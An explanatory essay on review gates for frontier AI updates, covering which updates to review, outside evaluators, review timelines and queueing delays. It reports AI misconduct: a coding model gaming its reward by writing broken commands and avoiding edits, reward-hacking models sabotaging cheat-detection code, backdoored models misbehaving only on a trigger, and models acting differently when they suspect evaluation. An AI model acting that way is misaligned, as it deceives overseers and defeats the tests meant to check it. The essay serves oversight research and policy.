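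Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not cross this threshold either. thezvi disputes that, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration inside the company, about 1.9 times the former pace. The estimate covers a period when Anthropic was already using a stronger internal model, so it doesn't settle the matter for Mythos 5.2. But with a central estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2, nobody can say with much confidence whether the company has crossed it. In its system cards, Anthropic also considers whether a twofold acceleration has been "sustained". That word does not appear in the policy's definition of the test, so a short-lived doubling could meet the written definition and still not count.

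The company also says its measures of acceleration lag behind events. A reviewer deciding whether to let a new checkpoint help build its successor would rely on figures from before that checkpoint existed.

### Three ways to decide which updates count

The thresholds describe finished models, but a review gate has to classify updates. It could classify them by the developer's goal, the content of the training data, or the measured change in the model's abilities and behaviour. Suppose the developer of version 5 plans three updates for the autumn.

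| Update | Reviewed under a purpose rule? | Reviewed under a data rule? | Reviewed under a measured-effect rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on virology papers, to help with laboratory work | Yes | Yes | Only if test results change enough |
| Fine-tuning on a broad set of scientific papers, some on virology, to improve summaries | No | Yes | Only if test results change enough |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks | No | No | Only if test results change enough |

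A purpose rule takes almost no effort to apply, because the developer already knows why it is making the update. It is also easy to evade, because the developer can describe almost any training as an effort to make the model more helpful. Under a data rule, an outsider can inspect the training data. Both rules can be applied before training begins, when there is no new model to test.

They also share the assumption that training on one subject mostly affects that subject. Experiments and the record of recent models are both evidence against it.

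### Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including answers that praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

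In one control, the team trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That copy gave almost no misaligned answers. This result is a particular problem for a rule based on training data, because an inspector sorting datasets by subject would have put both in the same category, though only one of them damaged the model. The damage depended on whether the answers looked like the work of someone deceiving the user.

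In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a specific marker appeared in the request. The model behaved normally unless the marker was present, so reviewers who didn't know about the marker would probably have approved the model.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. A rule based on purpose or data might flag the medical examples as sensitive, but it would be unlikely to flag the ones about sport.

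OpenAI researchers found part of the mechanism. Training on bad answers strengthened a pattern inside the model that is also active when it processes quotations from morally dubious characters, and this pattern then influenced its answers on every subject. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

These experiments used datasets made up entirely of bad examples, which developers have little reason to train on. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, is closer to normal development. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own production training where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unlike the training. When asked to help write software for detecting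 such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had made the cheats easier to discover, so the rate in ordinary training may be much lower. Still, a developer would have labelled this update as programming.

A measured-effect rule would not automatically catch these changes either. They do not necessarily make a model better at biology or hacking, so a reviewer who tested only for dangerous abilities might find no change. The tests also have to cover how the model tends to behave, which would have been necessary to catch the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

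### Dangerous ability from general training

Abilities also spread from one subject to another. In cyber operations, this happens because repairing a security flaw and exploiting one begin with the same steps. Both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does with unexpected input, and triggering the flaw to confirm it.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and attributed its hacking abilities to general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently. In one company test, which involved turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

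Anthropic gave a similar account of a later model, Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a general-purpose model without specific cyber training, whose cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains". Opus 5 still outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at cyber tasks. Neither account rests on a controlled experiment, because Anthropic did not train a second copy without the general coding improvements for comparison. Anthropic also knows its training data far better than outsiders do, and they have only its word for what the data contained.

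There is some evidence that leaving out cyber training limits a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, though it was comparable on many general tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's weakness in cyber attacks and biology partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. If so, the benefit was brief, because two months later the next model in the line, Opus 5.5, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026).

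General skill also raises scores in biology. In one of Anthropic's tests for CB-2, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but no explanation of what the scores mean. It has to predict scores for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. A model can do well at this largely by being good at data analysis and machine learning. Opus 5 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. An update intended to make version 5 better at statistics could therefore improve its result on a biological weapons test.

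Developers already rely on this connection when they assess models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the leading companies in that industry body, recommends comparing a new model with an older one on mathematics, scientific understanding and general problem-solving. Scores in these areas tend to predict performance in specialised fields. It would be inconsistent to treat general ability as a warning of dangerous ability but exempt updates that raise general ability from review.

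AI research is the hardest sensitive domain to separate from other training, because much of the work is programming. Any update that makes a model better at writing and debugging software will also make it more useful for building the next model.

### What data filtering can keep out

The best evidence that a domain can be separated comes from removing material before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Before training some of the models, they filtered out text that could help with biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

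The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. A model trained only to refuse dangerous questions still has the knowledge needed to answer them.

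Later work points the same way, though one result was less dramatic. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over guessing on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest model, the filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though their largest model was far smaller than the ones leading companies sell.

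These results are about what a model knows, so they apply less when it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. If version 5 had a filtered base and the developer gave it a search tool, the tool might return the same papers the filter removed. A model with strong general reasoning might also work out some of the missing steps from ordinary biology. A model with 6.9 billion weights is poorly suited to testing that possibility.

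Filtering is also much less promising for cyber operations. A developer can remove attack manuals from the training data, but most of the relevant skill comes from ordinary code, and a model trained without ordinary code would be of little use to programmers. Even in biology, filtering can make a model less useful to paying customers. The developer in our example sells to pharmaceutical companies, whose scientists may need some of the virology that a cautious filter would remove.

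A data rule is more useful where filtering works, because if a model was never trained on the dangerous material, new training on it is one of the main ways the model could learn it. Outside reviewers could concentrate on biological datasets and on tools that fetch documents, provided they could check that the original filtering was thorough. If a model was trained on unfiltered text, however, an update could improve its use of dangerous knowledge without adding any new knowledge.

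### A gate on labelled updates, and the cost of measuring them all

A review requirement that covered only updates labelled as biology or cyber would catch developers who openly set out to improve a model in those fields, but it would miss the general coding and reasoning updates that seem to have produced much of the recent growth in hacking ability. It would also miss narrow updates that change a model's behaviour broadly. Developers would have a reason to avoid the labels, too. A company that wanted a better model for laboratory work could mix its biology data into a broad science update and call it a general improvement.

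Labels are still useful at the gate before training, when there is no new version to measure. At the gates before internal deployment and public release, it is safer to measure every candidate version, whatever the developer was trying to improve.

Automated measurement is affordable. Anthropic gives run limits for its two automated CB-2 tests, the RNA task and another on predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble. If every run used its full allowance, the two tests together would take 1,168 hours on a graphics processor and 104 million tokens, or about $6,000 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour and $25 per million tokens. The runs can happen in parallel, so the model's part of the work would take roughly a day. Even a developer that released an update every week would spend about $300,000 a year on these two tests.

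Tests that need people are harder to repeat for every update. The two exercises for Mythos 5.2 had 32 places of 16 hours each, or 512 hours of skilled work, not counting grading. Repeating them for weekly updates would take more than 26,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 15 people. Many of them would have to be biologists with doctorates, and the graders would need at least as much expertise.

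Developers skip human tests when they think the result is obvious. Anthropic ran only automated weapons tests on Opus 5 because it judged that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on most of those tests and beat it on some, so the scores alone did not support that judgment. The company relied partly on a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none because the model spent hours re-verifying its own checks.

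In that case the cheap tests made Opus 5 look more dangerous than it was, which would have led to an unnecessary review at most. Underestimating the danger is more worrying. An update that stopped Opus 5 from checking excessively could make it far more capable on long projects while barely changing its scores on short ones. The developer would probably label that update a reliability improvement.

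Tests are also less reliable if models behave differently when tested. Help Net Security reports that, of recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 most often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running more of the same tests on every update would not solve that problem. Reviewers would also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary work, which do not exist for a new checkpoint until someone starts using it.

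## How outside reviewers test a model and how long they get

Outside reviewers need time to run tests like these and more time to interpret the results. The developer currently decides how much time they get. For recent models, the documented time has ranged from a few days to about three weeks.

### Checking the developer's work or running new tests

An outside reviewer can confirm the developer's own assessment, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use each approach.

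Reviewers can confirm a developer's findings by rerunning its tests. They seldom rerun everything, and concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They need nearly the same version of the model, plus the exact prompts and scoring rules. Reviewers can also study a test's design without running it. They might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Reading the design won't reveal a bug in the software that ran the quiz. In the broadest form of confirmation, reviewers check the developer's whole argument for weak steps, from the test results to the claim that the model is safe enough.

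METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, with varying access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. For a February 2026 Risk Report, METR also saw some of the unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research skill and a survey of how staff used the models, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published a second review of that report to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

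Reviewers who only confirm a developer's work start from the developer's idea of what could go wrong. Independent testing avoids this weakness. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that a check of the company's paperwork would probably have missed.

A reviewer who supplies expertise works more like a contractor. For example, a company without virologists might hire some to design a test. Their work can greatly improve the assessment, but they don't necessarily judge whether the company drew the right conclusion from it. Under a rule that required "external review" without specifying the reviewer's job, their work could still count as a review of the model.

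### A review from start to finish

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes most steps of the review in enough detail to follow.

**Scope.** The developer and the reviewer first agree on what the review will cover and its terms. SecureBio looked only at biology. A narrow scope can make a review almost worthless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

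SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will deploy, and for another without safety filters or safety training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI turned off its biology classifiers and also provided a variant that had not learned to refuse. SecureBio asked both versions to design DNA that would evade manufacturers' screening. The launch version refused. The variant set a new record on the task, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. Testing only the launch version would not have shown what the model could do once someone got around the refusals.

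Reviewers save time by reusing tests that the developer hasn't trained on. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private, plants markers in its tests to help detect leaks, and gives developers only summary scores. New tests take much longer. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes Anthropic's account of Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, expected its experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment.

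SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol four knowledge tests and three longer tasks, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that described it. Because a model's answers vary, the team ran one of the knowledge tests, World-Class Bio, at least ten times. This test covers niche biology that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's own biologists also questioned the model directly.

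The model beat every human expert on all four knowledge tests, and those scores looked alarming on their own. The biologists found the model a real help to experts on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but thought it still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

Reviewers usually show the developer a draft so that it can correct mistakes and ask for redactions. SecureBio lets developers remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. METR gave OpenAI preliminary findings from its review of GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. Lucas Sato of METR says the public report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the preliminary findings. He says none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

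The public may not see a review until the model is in use. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Five weeks later, on 12 March, METR (2026) published its review of the company's report on sabotage risks from that model.

Some testing can happen after release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's finished safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited set of organisations. The safeguards refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. Under a release gate, reviewers would need that result before the first customers got access.

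### Who can stop a release

A handful of organisations do much of this testing. METR concentrates on how well models can work on their own and do AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) are government bodies. Apollo Research specialises in deception, and SecureBio in biology.

None of the five reviewers can block a release. Even their access depends on the companies' goodwill, as Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, explains in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Reviewers can withhold an opinion. Apollo did so with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic released the model anyway.

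OpenAI requires GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use them internally. This evaluation is part of the company's own process, and no outside body has to approve the result.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that AI companies have all the bargaining power, so evaluators mostly choose which of the companies' terms they can accept. He wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

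### The time reviewers have had

The table gives the documented review times for models released in 2025 and 2026. Most come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes the companies' system cards and the evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the compilation and miclchen spot-checked the results, so entries could contain errors. The entry for GPT-6 Astra comes from a SecureBio disclosure that NPR reported.

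| Model | Released | Reviewer | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
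| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | US CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | US CAISI | One week |
| | | Apollo | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (5 agreed) |

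The usual reference point for the length of an outside evaluation is 20 business days, or four weeks. The EU Code of Practice gives this as a minimum for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an association of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, describes the same period as "often necessary" for all the stages of evaluating "substantially novel systems".

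GPT-5 came closest to the recommended time. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before release, though its evaluation took only three weeks of that time. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of which were weekdays. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio got a fifth of the recommended time and reduced the scope of its assessment.

Many developers brought in outside testers without publishing how long the testers had, so these figures are not a random sample. The reviewers in the table were also doing different work, so it is risky to infer a steady decline from GPT-5's three weeks to Astra's four days. UK AISI's three documented reviews for Anthropic are a fairer comparison. They lasted less than a week, eight days and three working days. Testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade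 Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expects this to get worse.

AEF-1's four-week figure is for substantially novel systems, so developers can reasonably argue that some of these models did not need that long. Opus 4.6, for example, came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. But it is hard to tell whether a model is substantially novel without testing it. The standard's main practical effect so far may be disclosure. SecureBio follows it, which is why the public knows how little time its team had with Astra.

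### What limits the reviewers

Longer deadlines would help, but reviewers would still be short of people. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. SecureBio tripled its AI team in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Hiring is difficult because people who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them or have friends there.

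Limited access can constrain a review as much as limited time. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer limits how many requests they can make. Suppose a review has 500 tasks, each run ten times, and each run lasts an hour. If the connection allows 20 runs at once, the tests take 250 hours, or more than ten days nonstop. With 100 at once, they take just over two days. A developer could therefore shorten some reviews considerably by giving testers more capacity, without delaying the release.

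Hard tests have become expensive too. Many leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results hardly distinguish them. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder test that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Even 30 flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, before the cost of running the test, and some would become useless as software makers found and fixed them.

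Some models recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. If he is right, reviewers will have to build tests that look like ordinary work, which takes longer than running old ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, is less pessimistic about what tests can establish. He told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

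Companies also have a good reason to limit access, because an evaluator with an unreleased model is a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that staff had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time. A review requirement that sent every model, without its safeguards, to five outside organisations would give attackers five more targets.

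### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can have outside reviewers work inside the company instead of sending models out. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR staff had begun work as embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share design details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

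Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are much better for METR than those of the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic had the right to suppress altogether, though it did not use that right.

Anthropic plans two lower levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio has this level of access for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August Risk Report. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has also promised to introduce embedded evaluators.

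A month earlier, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for:

- evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings;
- several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to disagree in public;
- openness about methods, findings and terms of access, with only time-limited redactions and a direct line to the company's board;
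- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equal to that of the senior staff who do comparable work.

METR meets some of these conditions because it controls its conclusions, takes no payment for the work and has access close to that of Anthropic's own assessors. But it is the only organisation at the top level, and SecureBio needs permission to publish, which doesn't fit the letter's call for openness. Accenture, another of Anthropic's new evaluation partners, also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, the kind of commercial tie the letter rules out. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

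Embedding should save time because evaluators who already know the company's tools don't have to negotiate access for each new model and can examine a checkpoint while training continues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks testing should happen during training, because a misaligned model could already cause harm then or in internal tests. The arrangement is too new to show how much time it will save. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's eleven-week study of acceleration at Anthropic was a separate project that began earlier.

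Evaluators may become too close to the people they assess, or too dependent on them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

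Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. It is imperfect mainly because bank examiners work for a government agency and the bank can't dismiss them. The number of evaluators also matters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents.

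Secrecy is another problem. METR published its heavily redacted study of acceleration with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. AI evaluators mostly have to use judgement, whereas accountants can check a company's books against accepted rules. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that other people can judge it too.

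Embedding evaluators inside the company therefore seems a good way to gather evidence, because they can quickly find out what a checkpoint does, but it seems a poor way to make the final decision. If a gate also required approval, the power to withhold it would be safer with a body that the company didn't choose and couldn't dismiss.

Embedded staff could also allow some reviews to run independently of releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that companies were using internally, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals regardless of releases. Such a review would cover models that never went on sale, but it could not replace a gate, because a company might train and use a new model between reviews.

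### Is the reviewed version the one people use?

Many reviewers have tested something other than the final product. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio saw several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and based its main results on one it understood to be representative of the launch version. If developers keep training while reviewers work, the tested version will differ somewhat from the released one, and the public can't tell by how much.

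Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much the public can tell about model updates. Their Silent Updates scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, records of changes and the link between a safety evaluation and a particular version. The nine companies scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched archived pages and technical documentation for a counterexample. The co-author who had not done the scoring then audited the evidence.

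Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, and six compare the safety of different versions. To connect an evaluation to a product, an outsider needs the evaluation to name one fixed version that customers can still use, and to describe the method clearly enough for someone else to repeat the test. The outsider also has to know which version produced a given answer from the live service. Abraham and Bucknall found that this information was rare or missing, so outsiders couldn't match any of the nine services to its evaluation.

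An evaluation can change after publication. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release, to clarify which tests it had built after training and to say more about their limits. It recorded the revision in a public log, so readers can see that the text changed, but anyone who relied on the first version would still have to go back and check.

Repeated tests through ordinary customer access, like those in Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger, can show that a system's behaviour has shifted, but they can't prove that the company is running the version reviewers approved. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's deployment records might be able to prove this by comparing a code calculated from the approved weights with one calculated from the weights in use, and doing the same for the system prompt and classifiers. This check would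 take far less time than another round of tests, and publishing only whether the codes matched would reveal no trade secrets.

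## How a review queue slows model updates

Suppose the developer of version 5 produces an update every week, and outside reviewers must approve each one before customers get it. A single team reviews one update at a time and spends 20 business days on each, the period the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A year has about 260 business days, so the team finishes 13 reviews while the developer produces 52 updates. By the end of the year, 39 updates are waiting, and the newest will wait three years for its result.

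The weekly schedule and the single team are illustrative assumptions. A real developer would submit its latest version whenever the team became free and drop any older updates still waiting. Customers would then get 13 updates a year, each containing about four weeks of changes. An update would be four weeks old when it reached them and eight weeks old when the next one replaced it, for an average of six weeks. Without review, the average would be half a week.

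### Keeping up with weekly updates

With enough reviewers, the developer could keep its weekly schedule. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If one update arrives each week and each review takes four weeks, four updates are under review at any moment, so the developer needs four teams, each taking every fourth update. The law holds however irregular the arrivals are, provided the queue isn't growing.

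With four review teams, customers would again get an update every week, but each would still arrive four weeks late, because only faster reviews can shorten the delay. If each team had five people, this one product would occupy 20 specialists, in a field with only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

### Why waits grow before reviewers run out of time

Real submissions don't arrive on a schedule, and some reviews take much longer than others. The simplest standard model of an irregular queue has one formula for the average time from submission to result:

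mean time in system = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of submissions a month, and μ (mu) is the number of reviews the team could finish in a month if it always had work. The formula assumes that submissions arrive randomly and independently, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one team handles submissions in the order they arrive and that nobody withdraws. The result is a long-run average, which exists only if λ is smaller than μ.

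Suppose the team can finish two reviews a month. If it receives one submission a month, each takes an average of 1/(2 − 1), or one month, half of it spent waiting and half in review. At 1.8 submissions a month, the average rises to 1/(2 − 1.8), or five months, of which four and a half are spent waiting. At two or more submissions a month, the queue grows without limit.

The wait gets so long because reviewers can't use idle time to review submissions that haven't arrived yet. If nothing arrives for three weeks and then three submissions arrive together, two of them have to wait. A team that is busy 90% of the time rarely has a gap long enough to catch up.

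The table shows how the average changes with the load and with two possible remedies. All the inputs are invented.

| Situation | Submissions a month | Reviews possible a month | Average time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 1 | 2 | 1 month |
| Moderate load | 1.5 | 2 | 2 months |
| Heavy load | 1.8 | 2 | 5 months |
| Heavy load, half the submissions exempted | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 months |
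| Heavy load, reviewers 25% faster | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 months |
| Heavy load, second team sharing the queue | 1.8 | 4 | 0.6 months |

Exempting half the submissions cuts the average wait from five months to less than one, if the exempted updates would have taken as long to review as the others. If a reviewer could have cleared each of them in an hour, exempting them would free almost no time, and the rest would wait about as long as before.

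Adding even a quarter more reviewer capacity removes most of the wait. The last row uses the two-team version of the formula and assumes that whichever team is free takes the next submission. If each team had its own queue and received half the submissions, the average would be 0.9 months, because one team could be idle while work piled up at the other.

When a queue is heavily loaded, a small increase in work can also make delays much longer. If reviewers send back one submission in ten and the developer resubmits it, with the same chance of failing again, the 1.8 new submissions a month require two reviews a month, and the queue never stops growing. If AI assistance instead lets the developer submit 10% more often, or 1.98 times a month, the formula gives an average wait of 50 months, though the queue would take years to reach that point and developers would give up long before then.

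The formula overstates the wait if reviews have a fixed length. With 1.8 submissions a month and exactly half a month per review, the average time from submission to decision is 2.75 months rather than five. If submissions also came at even intervals, none would wait for its review to start. But the formula understates the wait if submissions come in clusters, as AI releases often do.

### How often companies release models

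Epoch AI's table of models gives release dates for the leading companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The gaps between releases in that series, including the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, were 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days, or about 52 on average. Anthropic's gaps from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 were 73, 70 and 42 days. A four-week review would therefore take up about half of OpenAI's average gap and all of its shortest ones.

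A developer can work on its next model during a review, so it can just about keep up a release every four weeks with a four-week review if the reviewers serve nobody else. But reviewers usually serve other developers too. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. If the companies had submitted all four on those dates to a single team that reviewed them one at a time, taking four weeks each, the team would have finished the last one on 28 May, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.8, two versions after Opus 4.6.

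Commercial leads are also short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on Epoch AI's index of general ability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that expects a lead that short will resist losing four weeks of it to a review.

Other developers have more time between releases. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A four-week review would take up about 15% of that six-month cycle.

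Named releases are only some of the model changes that a gate might cover, since companies also alter their systems between releases.

### A coding model that changes every five hours

The fastest documented updates are to Composer, a programming model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains the model on users' reactions and can deploy a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

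Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns their reactions into reward signals, uses them to adjust the weights, and runs its own tests to check whether the new checkpoint is worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

At that speed, a four-week review would last 134 cycles. By Little's law, reviewers approving every checkpoint would have 134 under review at once. The delay would also undermine the training method, which works best when users react to the same version that Cursor is training. With a four-week queue, users would be reacting to a model that the company had long since changed. Jackson and colleagues say that this mismatch makes training harder and raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

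Composer is unusual in changing several times a day. In an earlier post about another of its models, Cursor noted that most providers give users a new model only every few months. But programming ability is hard to separate from ability in cyber operations and AI research, so a review requirement for sensitive domains could well apply to a coding model that changes this often.

Composer also developed faults in training that an outside reviewer would want to know about. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model wrote a tool command incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by writing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring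 and changed the reward.

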